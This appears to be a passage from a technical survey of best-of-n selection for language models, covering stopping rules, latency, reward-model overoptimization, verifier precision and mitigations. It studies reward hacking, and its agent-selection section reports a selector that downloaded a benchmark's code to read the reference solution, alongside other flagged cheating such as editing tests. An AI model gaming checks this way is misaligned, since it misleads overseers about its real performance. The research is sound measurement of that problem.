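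With a fixed n, the best of n candidates scores n/(n + 1) on average, so the net value after deducting 0.02 per candidate is n/(n + 1) − 0.02n. This peaks at 0.74, when n = 6. The table repeats the calculation for a larger and a smaller deduction.

| Cost per draw | τ | Average draws | Net value | Best fixed n | Its net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.74 |
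| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 13 | 0.86 |

Doubling the average number of draws is worthwhile only if the cost per draw falls to a quarter of its previous value. Some requests take many draws. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, about one request in nine takes more than ten. A developer can set a maximum number of draws and show the best candidate found by then, without having to change τ.

A system can also use a single threshold to decide when to stop revising one draft. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) reports that each round of revision improved the output less than the one before, while the total computation grew steadily. Stopping at a fixed quality threshold consistently did better than stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

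### Learning the scores while drawing

The right τ depends on the prompt's score distribution, which the system has to estimate as it draws. Kalayci and colleagues start with a minimum number of draws, then fit a curve to the scores above the median, since low scores don't affect τ. From the curve they compute a deliberately high estimate of τ, which falls towards the true value as candidates accumulate. The high estimate makes the system draw a little too long at first, when it has little evidence for stopping.

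To decide whether another draw is worthwhile, a system needs scores and costs in the same units. One method estimates the 99th percentile of scores for replies to the prompt and gives any reply at or above it a value of 1. A reply scoring one point below that threshold gets 0.54. A developer who can't assign a cost to a draw can set a target value, such as 0.9, and have the system stop when a reply reaches it.

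The researchers tested the method on 200 prompts, with 960 stored replies per prompt and eight pairings of generator and reward model. The 15–35% saving over best-of-n was largest for strict targets. When both methods averaged the same number of draws, the adaptive one won more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, as judged by the reward model.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. It draws three candidates, estimates both quantities, and updates the estimates after each further draw. It then calculates how many standard deviations the best score is above the mean, and uses a precomputed table to find the expected gain from drawing again. It stops when that gain is too small to justify the extra computation. It therefore draws more candidates when scores vary widely, because the next one could be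 much better, and stops early when all the candidates score about the same, even if they are all bad.

The table compares BEACON with best-of-32 on mathematics problems, using the same reward model for both. The first three columns of figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Generator | One draw | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.0 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 15.8 |
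| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 5.0 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, BEACON kept 90% of the improvement over one draw while using a fifth of the candidates. It lost more on open-ended instructions, where its win rate against GPT-4's replies was 33.5%, compared with 36.0% for best-of-32.

A method can nearly match best-of-32 with far fewer draws, because the last 20 or so candidates add little. A fairer comparison gives BEACON and best-of-N the same average number of draws, and Wan and colleagues report that BEACON was still more accurate. For the strongest generator, though, a vote that stopped once the leading answer was clear scored 93.8% with 3.8 draws and needed no reward model. The reward model in the table has 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Qwen2.5-7B, and the count of draws doesn't include the compute needed to run it. A reward model with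 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same results. Both stopping methods treat the score as accurate, and if it is flawed, extra draws can make the result worse.

### What waiting does to the choice

If a reply takes ten seconds, drawing five candidates one after another takes 50 seconds, but drawing them all at once may take little more than ten. Larger batches take somewhat longer, because a batch isn't finished until its longest reply is. If reply times are spread evenly between 5 and 15 seconds, a batch of four takes 13 seconds on average and a batch of 16 takes 14.4.

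Jacobson and colleagues compromise by drawing at most two batches. After the first, the system estimates the percentile u of its best reply. The expected gain from N more candidates is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

For N = 1 this equals (1 − u)²/2, as before. If the best reply so far is at the 80th percentile, drawing a second batch of five has an expected gain of 0.077. If each candidate subtracts 0.005 from that gain and each second of waiting subtracts 0.01, the second batch is worth drawing only if it takes less than 5.2 seconds. The system predicts this time from how long the first batch took, so it tends to stop when the server is busy.

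In simulations by Jacobson and colleagues, their method's savings over best-of-40 depended heavily on how the server handles large batches. They compared the two at equal quality, adding waiting time to the number of draws. If waiting time didn't count, their method saved 10%, compared with the 49% that drawing one at a time could save if the score distribution were known. If waiting time counted but a large batch took no longer than a small one, the method saved at most 0.5%, so the system might as well draw all its candidates at once. If the time instead grew in proportion to batch size, as on a full server, the method saved 14% to 28%.

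A developer choosing how many candidates to draw also has to consider how waiting affects users. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They used days when a provider was congested to separate the effect of waiting from that of the answer. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations, and typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds made almost no difference. The median answer took 20 seconds, so generating five answers one after another would take 100 seconds. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where waits were about that long, follow-up questions were 3.6 percentage points less common than in the fastest tenth.

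People may be less patient with other products. Chen and colleagues studied 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, with a median wait of six seconds, and found that most of the loss occurred once replies were slower than the fastest tenth. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that longer delays made virtual agents seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again.

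A short wait before the first word may even make a reply seem better. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that started replying after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay didn't change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited only two seconds rated its replies less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. For tasks like these, a system probably has time to draw and score one batch of short candidates.

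Best-of-n also rules out streaming the reply as the model writes it. On compar:IA, visitors sometimes saw a stored answer all at once instead of watching the model write it. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. The stored answers hadn't been selected from several candidates, but a selected reply shown all at once might have the same disadvantage. Playing it back at reading speed might avoid this but would add to the total wait, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

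## Why can choosing among more candidates make the result worse?

Sampling more candidates raises the chance of finding a good output, but also the chance of including a bad one that the score overrates. Best-of-n chooses by score alone, so it picks the bad one if that one scores highest. If this happens more often as n grows, the chosen output gets worse on average even though its score keeps rising.

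### The winner's curse

Best-of-n is subject to what economists call the winner's curse. In an auction for drilling rights, the company that most overestimates the oil in the ground tends to make the highest bid. Similarly, if a candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, the top-scoring candidate will usually be better than average but also have a positive error, so its score overstates its quality.

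Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of this effect when quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

Here V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, half of the winner's lead comes from quality and the rest from error. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the winner among 16 candidates scores 2.5 points above average, but its quality is 1.25 points above average. With 100 candidates, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8.

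The winner's score is therefore a poor estimate of its quality, and a threshold that a developer calibrated on single draws will be too lenient for winners. However, quality still rises with n in this example, so this kind of error makes the gain from selection smaller than the scores imply but doesn't make the result worse.

Choosing among more candidates lowers quality only if the largest scoring errors belong to bad candidates. If 1% of candidates are useless but have a feature that makes them outscore all the rest, best-of-100 shows one of them 63% of the time.

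### The precision of a pass/fail check

A verifier has no top score to inflate, but it may still pass bad candidates. Let b be the share of candidates that are good, t the share of good ones that pass, and f the share of bad ones that pass. The precision of what passes is

precision = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a test suite passes 90% of good programs and 5% of bad ones. If one program in ten is good, then out of 1,000 programs, 90 of the 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones pass. The precision (the share of passing programs that are good) is 90/135, or 67%. If only one in a hundred is good, 9 good programs and about 50 bad ones pass, and the precision is 15%.

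Drawing again after a failure doesn't raise the chance that a passing program is correct. The draws are independent, so for a given problem, a program that passes on the tenth draw is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. More draws only make it more likely that the user gets a program at all.

Precision can rise only if the generator or the check improves. The check multiplies the odds that a program is good by t/f, which is 18 here. If one program in a hundred is good, reaching 90% precision would require multiplying the odds by 891, so the check could pass no more than about 0.1% of bad programs.

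This limits the accuracy a weak model can reach by trying repeatedly. If 67% of its passing programs are correct, no number of attempts will let it match a stronger model that gets 70% right on the first attempt.

### Weak models and incomplete tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few tests, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. They generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

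Among programs that passed the tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. The share of wrong programs rose almost linearly as models got weaker, across several model families including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command. Much of the difference between weaker and stronger models came from a subset of problems with poor tests. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

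The researchers read ten of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. A few of these failures are debatable, since some problems don't specify what to do with an empty list. But the wrong programs that passed the original tests were also worse at following instructions on naming and comments, which suggests that strict tests don't fully explain the failures.

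Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct program, subtracted up to eight for a wrong program that passed the tests, and gave zero for showing nothing. A hypothetical example shows why the best number of attempts can be very low. Suppose a model gets 80% of its programs right on half of the problems and 1% right on the other half. The tests again pass 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, and a wrong program that passes loses four points. The average score per problem is 0.25 points with at most two attempts, 0.19 with at most three, and −0.27 with at most ten.

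By the third attempt, the system has a passing program for 98% of the easy problems. Later attempts mostly add programs for the hard problems, and 85% of those programs are wrong. With ten attempts, the system does worse than it would by never showing anything, even though computation carries no penalty.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern. When an error did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. When errors were harmful enough, it was best to make no attempts. When errors did little harm, some models benefited from many more attempts, and the researchers could not explain why these models differed from the rest.

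These numbers may not apply to current coding agents because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the problems are short. People also wrote the tests, which passed every correct program, while many systems now use tests written by a model. The precision formula gives the same kind of ceiling for any check that passes some wrong programs, regardless of the model's age.

The researchers could see these errors only because they measured the results with more tests than they had used to select the programs.

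### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem has a similar weakness, because faulty steps can lead to the right answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read models' solutions step by step. The readers rejected solutions with missing steps, unjustified assumptions, calculation errors or misunderstood concepts, but ignored slips that made no difference. In one solution, the model assumed three values of an unknown function and got the right answer from them.

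Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters were tested on problems ranging from school competitions to olympiads. Accuracy generally rose with the number of candidates, whether it was measured by right answers or by sound solutions. The gap between the two measures persisted, so adding candidates did not reduce the problem of right answers with flawed solutions.

Flawed solutions were more common on harder problems. This fits Brown and colleagues' earlier finding that more than 90% of a small model's correct answers to grade-school problems had sound reasoning. Specialization mattered more than size. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters had a smaller share of flawed solutions than a general model with 70 billion.

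The study also shows that coverage can overstate how much better selection would help. On a set of competition problems, coverage was far above the accuracy of best-of-n when solutions were graded only on their final answers, which suggested that the selector had missed many correct solutions. The gap shrank when people checked the reasoning, because many of the missed solutions had reached the right answer through flawed steps.

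A user who needs only the number may not care how the model got it, but a student trying to learn the method will. The study didn't include models trained to reason at length before answering, so the share of flawed solutions may differ for current models.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Selecting by a numerical score can make the result worse. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to compare pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then selected replies with a small reward model and scored the selected replies with the large one.

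The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the following curve fitted the true reward for best-of-n:

R = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is about 0.75 with six candidates, peaks at 1 with 147, and falls back to 0.75 with 22,000, which take thousands of times as much work as six.

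The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores for length even after extra length stops helping. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from thousands of candidates then favors replies with this unhelpful extra length. The experiment leaves out another source of error because it treated the large reward model's scores as the true quality of each reply, whereas human labelers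 can prefer replies that only look good.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer models to study how much preference data is needed. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward.

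This peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) grows very slowly, from 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse. The trend also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the preferences.

More data also makes it safer to draw more candidates. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. The KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, so n can grow about as fast as the number of relevant comparisons.

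### When wrong answers have the highest scores

Gao's curve describes the fall but doesn't predict when it will happen for a particular problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers a theory for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With many candidates, the outcome therefore depends on how often correct and wrong candidates get very high scores (the upper tails of the two score distributions).

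Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, with averages μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, where c stands for correct and w for wrong. With two candidates, accuracy improves if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one, which depends on the averages. With many, the top score in each group is roughly

μ + σ × √(2 log n)

The second term keeps growing, so the group with the wider spread eventually wins, even if its average is lower. This gives four patterns:

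| Correct answers' average score | Correct answers' spread | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Wider | Rises towards 100% |
| Lower | Wider | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Higher | Narrower | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Lower | Narrower | Falls towards 0% |

In the third pattern, a developer who tests a few values of n sees improvement and may conclude that more is better. Setting the two top scores equal gives the point where wrong answers catch up:

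n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is 0.3 larger, n* is about 259. If it is 0.5 larger, n* is about 7. A small change in spread can therefore reduce the number of useful candidates from hundreds to a handful.

The formula gives only a rough scale, not the best n, partly because it ignores how many candidates are correct. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct candidates and 1.3 for wrong ones, correct candidates score 1 point higher on average, and only one candidate in ten is correct. With ten candidates, the top wrong score is already higher on average than the top correct one, although n* is 259. Yet selection still helps, because best-of-10 is right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a single draw.

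In this theory, selecting with an imperfect score reduces errors slowly even in the favorable cases. When the scores of correct answers have the wider spread, the error rate falls roughly as a power of n, the number of candidates, while a perfect selector's error rate falls exponentially.

### How often this happens with real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had published, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. They scored the answers with six recent reward models. Correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average but the scores of wrong answers were more spread out. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that accuracy will rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows.

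The turning point n* varies widely when the formula is applied to the reported averages for each set of problems. It is about 4 for a reward model called RAMO on competition mathematics answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 280 for a small Skywork reward model on grade-school problems. In some cases, the two spreads are so close that n* is far larger than the number of candidates any system could draw.

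Accuracy across all the problems nevertheless kept rising up to 8,192 candidates with the four reward models in the detailed results. It fell only on the problems where the researchers found that selection was harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the reward models. The last column shows the results of using a rule, explained below, that stops drawing candidates early.

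| Reward model and problems | 32 candidates | 512 | 8,192 | 8,192 with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B, all | 32.6 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork 1.7B, harmful group | 15.8 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Ai2 8B, all | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Ai2 8B, harmful group | 19.0 | 17.4 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

The losses in the harmful group were large, but gains elsewhere outweighed them. The drop at 8,192 candidates may look sharper than it would in use, because the candidates are drawn from a pool of 10,000. When 8,192 are drawn, the result for each problem depends heavily on whether the top-scoring answer in the pool is correct.

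Overall accuracy keeps rising even though 71% of cases meet the conditions for an eventual fall. One reason is that the fall may come only after more than 8,192 candidates. Another is that a wide spread of scores doesn't always mean many very high scores. For most of the reward models, the scores of Llama's wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, so much of the spread came from obviously bad answers, which are never chosen. The normal distribution also fitted badly in many cases. With the Skywork 1.7B model, the scores of wrong answers passed a standard test for normality only 23% of the time.

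The stored answers also come from generators released in 2024 or earlier, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-12B, which are weak by current standards. A stronger generator would write fewer wrong answers, but those might be more convincing, so the turning points could move in either direction.

### A stopping rule without correctness labels

In use, a system doesn't know which candidates are correct, so it can't calculate n* directly. Yano and colleagues estimate it from the scores alone:

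1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the one with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
4. If the lower one has the wider spread, calculate n* from the two averages and spreads.
5. Stop if the number drawn has reached n*, and show the best candidate so far. Otherwise draw another and repeat, up to a fixed maximum.

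With a maximum of 8,192, the rule used 28% fewer draws with the Skywork model in the table and 32% fewer with Ai2's. It recovered only part of the loss on the harmful group, and overall accuracy stayed the same or rose by less than a point. With lower maximums, it sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. With the Skywork model and a maximum of 512, it used 21% fewer draws, but accuracy fell from 35.5% to 35.3%. The rule's main benefit is therefore that it reduces computation. At the same average number of draws, it did about as well as, or better than, five versions of Kalayci and colleagues' stopping method.

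The third step is the weakest. In 11% of cases, wrong answers had the higher average score, so the method would label the two groups backwards. This does harm only if the scores of correct answers also have the wider spread, which happened in 1.4% of cases, because the rule then stops before accuracy recovers. The two fitted groups may also be unrelated to correctness. If every candidate is wrong, the method still divides the scores into two groups, which might be short answers and long ones.

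### Choosing each step of an agent's work

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues found gains from selection and no sign of this harm in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (November 2026). They applied selection to each step of an agent's work instead of to finished attempts. At every step, the generator proposes four or eight actions, such as commands to run. A second model, the selector, compares them side by side and chooses the one it judges most likely to make progress. The system carries out only that action, then repeats the process with the result.

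The test used 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts per task. The table gives percentages of attempts, averaged over two selectors, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The last column is the number of passes divided by the sum of passes and wrong submissions.

| Generator | Actions per step | Passed | Wrong submission | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3 | 20.2 | 78 |
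| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 80 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7 | 20.9 | 79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5 | 44.9 | 51 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 58 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2 | 34.6 | 61 |

The selectors didn't use the hidden tests that decided whether an attempt passed, so the gains aren't just higher scores from the selector. Qwen submitted fewer wrong results. K2-Horizon submitted about as many wrong results as before, but was less likely to run out of room in its context, the amount of text it can process at once. K2-Horizon passed slightly less often with eight actions than with four, but the difference was nine attempts out of 712, too few to show a decline.

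Choosing actions for apparent progress might also favor cheating, such as editing the tests or looking up the solution. To check this, Bhandari and colleagues had an AI judge examine all 2,300 attempts that passed. It flagged 17 as cheating, which included 0.9% of the attempts made without selection and 0.7% of those made with it. The count didn't rise with the number of actions to choose from. There were nine cases with four actions and four cases with eight.

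These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the selectors, so it might have missed shortcuts that the selector also considered legitimate. The check covered only cheating, so a program with an ordinary bug that the hidden tests missed, like those in the study by Stroebl and colleagues, would still count as a legitimate pass.

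In one flagged attempt at an ambiguous task, the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution.

Several differences could explain why more choice helped here. The selectors, which each solve more than 80% of the benchmark's tasks by themselves, were stronger than the generators, so they should make fewer errors that let a weak generator's bad actions win. The selectors also compared the actions directly, so no action could win through an inflated numerical score, though a direct comparison can still be wrong. The agent also saw the result of each action before the next choice, so it could often correct a bad choice, whereas in ordinary best-of-n the choice is final.

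Another possible explanation is that four or eight candidates are too few to reach the turning point. But the system chooses at each step, and these choices add up over an attempt. By the KL formula, one choice among four adds at most 0.64 nats, so an average attempt of about 41 steps could reach 26 nats. Gao and colleagues reached only 10 nats with 60,000 candidates. The actual total is probably much lower than 26, because the proposed actions are often similar. Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization.

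The study doesn't separate these explanations. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a selector weaker than the generator, more than eight actions per step, or numerical scoring of each action. The theory and the earlier experiments suggest that more candidates would make the result worse under those conditions.

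## How can a selection step be made harder to fool?

Best-of-n always shows the candidate with the highest score, so one inflated score can decide the result. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making the choice depend less on the top score and by making scores harder to inflate.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one of them at random, with higher scores favored. If r_i is the score of candidate i, the system shows it with probability

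e^(λ × r_i) / Σ e^(λ × r_j), summed over the n candidates j

The setting λ controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the outputs follow the reference distribution as if there were no selection. As λ grows very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. With three candidates that score 3, 2 and 0, the top one has a 33% chance of being chosen at λ = 0, 71% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3.

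Each extra candidate makes selection stricter in ordinary best-of-n, but in soft best-of-n with a fixed λ, extra candidates eventually make almost no difference. This is because the output distribution approaches the exponentially tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, whose λ is the reciprocal of the λ used here, proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 100 candidates and scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 0.014 nats at λ = 2 and 0.37 nats at λ = 5.

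A sufficiently inflated raw score can still defeat the method. If one bad reply scores 10 points above 99 others and λ is 1, the system shows the bad reply 99.6% of the time. Converting scores to percentiles prevents this, because no candidate can then be more than e^λ times as likely as another.

The developer still has to choose λ. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) choose it using a set of replies whose true quality is known. They look for the λ at which score percentile and true quality have zero covariance among the outputs the system would show. At a smaller λ, higher-scoring outputs are still better on average, so favoring them more strongly helps, but raising λ past the zero-covariance point lowers true quality.

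One test used a score that was correct except in its top 5%, where better replies got lower scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Another test used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels reversed in some runs. Soft selection reached peak true reward and stayed there as candidates were added. When a score was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means not selecting at all.

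The labels used to set λ could instead be used to set n. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests, a well-chosen n also avoided the fall in quality, and it requires fewer draws.

### Penalizing distance from the reference distribution

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why best-of-n loses quality when n is too large. Let ε² be the squared difference between score and true quality, averaged over the generator's ordinary outputs. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the quality that best-of-n loses compared with an ideal system is at most

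C/n + √(n × ε²)

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a good candidate is more likely to be among the outputs, and the second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely. A scoring error on a very rare output hardly affects ε², but selection can make that output common. The n that minimizes the bound grows as the score improves, and cutting ε to an eighth makes this n about four times as large.

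Huang and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient. For each output of the ideal system, they divide the probability that the ideal system writes it by the probability that the generator does, then average these ratios over the ideal system's outputs. Suppose 2% of a generator's outputs are correct, and the ideal system writes only those, in the same proportions. The ideal system is then 50 times as likely as the generator to write each correct output, so C is 50. A lower C is better, and it doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Coverage usually means something else, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, which rises as the system draws more candidates and is better when higher.

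Their alternative maximizes the average score minus β times the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² over the generator's outputs. Squaring the ratio makes it very costly to turn a rare output into a common one. The best distribution under this penalty is

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c) / β)

where c is the cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's weight therefore grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, which is also the stopping threshold in the Pandora's box problem when each draw costs 0.02, because the two equations are the same. Outputs below 0.8 never appear, an output at 0.9 becomes five times as likely, and the top output becomes ten times as likely.

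This tenfold limit holds however many candidates the system draws. If one reply in 10,000 is dangerous and gets the highest score, users see it at most once in 1,000 requests. Best-of-1,000 would show it in almost one request in ten.

The system applies the rule by estimating c from a batch of candidates, then accepting candidates at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss stays within a fixed bound for any sufficiently large number of draws. Quality can still fall as draws increase, but only within that bound, whereas best-of-n has no such limit.

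They tested both methods on grade-school mathematics with the small model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single draw.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | χ² rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

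The χ² rule made a clear difference only with the weakest reward model, and many of the differences in the wider set of tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors the rule, because the researchers used the best β for each case but did not adjust n for best-of-n. The right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know in practice.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar candidates

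The χ² rule limits every output in the same way, whether or not its score is likely to be wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of individual candidates that are unlike those the reward model was trained on. This is a form of pessimism, which in machine learning means assuming the worst when there is little evidence.

They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical replies. The network predicts well on familiar text and badly on unusual text, so its error measures how unfamiliar a candidate is. The system then ranks candidates by

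adjusted score = score − weight × prediction error

Training requires only prompts and the generator's replies to them, without correctness labels. The extra computation is about the same as scoring the candidate a second time.

Yu and colleagues trained the network on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and tested it on GSM8K, on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Llama-3.2-3B generated the candidates. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The first column of figures shows the best result at any number of candidates, and the others show results with 512 candidates.

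| Problems | Score alone, best n | Score alone | Score and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the grade-school problems, the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline and beat the best result for the score alone. On the other two sets, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most typical reply, was more accurate than using the reward model at all. The gains from the penalty therefore partly reflect how poor the reward model's score was.

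Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, even though the answer was not in the required format. The penalty moved that answer to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Like minimum Bayes risk selection, the penalty can also reject a reply that differs from the others because it is unusually good.

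The larger networks had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but were slightly less accurate as detectors, apparently because they could also predict the activations on unusual replies. Predicting a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model worked much less well, with at most 74.9% accuracy at 512 candidates.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models. If only one model overrates a bad reply, the other scores can offset the error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree.

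Researchers trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They combined the five scores for each candidate by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With up to 12,500 candidates, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty both prevented any visible fall in true reward. The average failed to prevent a fall when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. All three methods outperformed a typical single reward model, by up to 30% with correct labels and 75% with the noisy ones.

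Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. Some of their ensembles combined reward models that shared their pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) and differed only in the random seed used for the later training on preferences. In others, each model was also pretrained with its own seed. A larger reward model rated the summary chosen by best-of-n above an unselected one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to choose, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separate-pretraining ensemble.

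Separate pretraining helps because it makes the models' errors less alike. All models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

All members of the ensemble shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this most clearly when they trained generators on the ensemble's score. About 8% of answers in the preference data were in list format, compared with roughly 50% after training, and summaries doubled in length. No member gave these outputs a low score, because all of them had learned to overrate the same features.

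Averaging can't remove these shared errors. Under the correction pollsters use for correlated samples, five reward models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that figure above 1.7. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) attributes the gap between score and true quality to the errors the models share, which best-of-n then amplifies. Agreement among the models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

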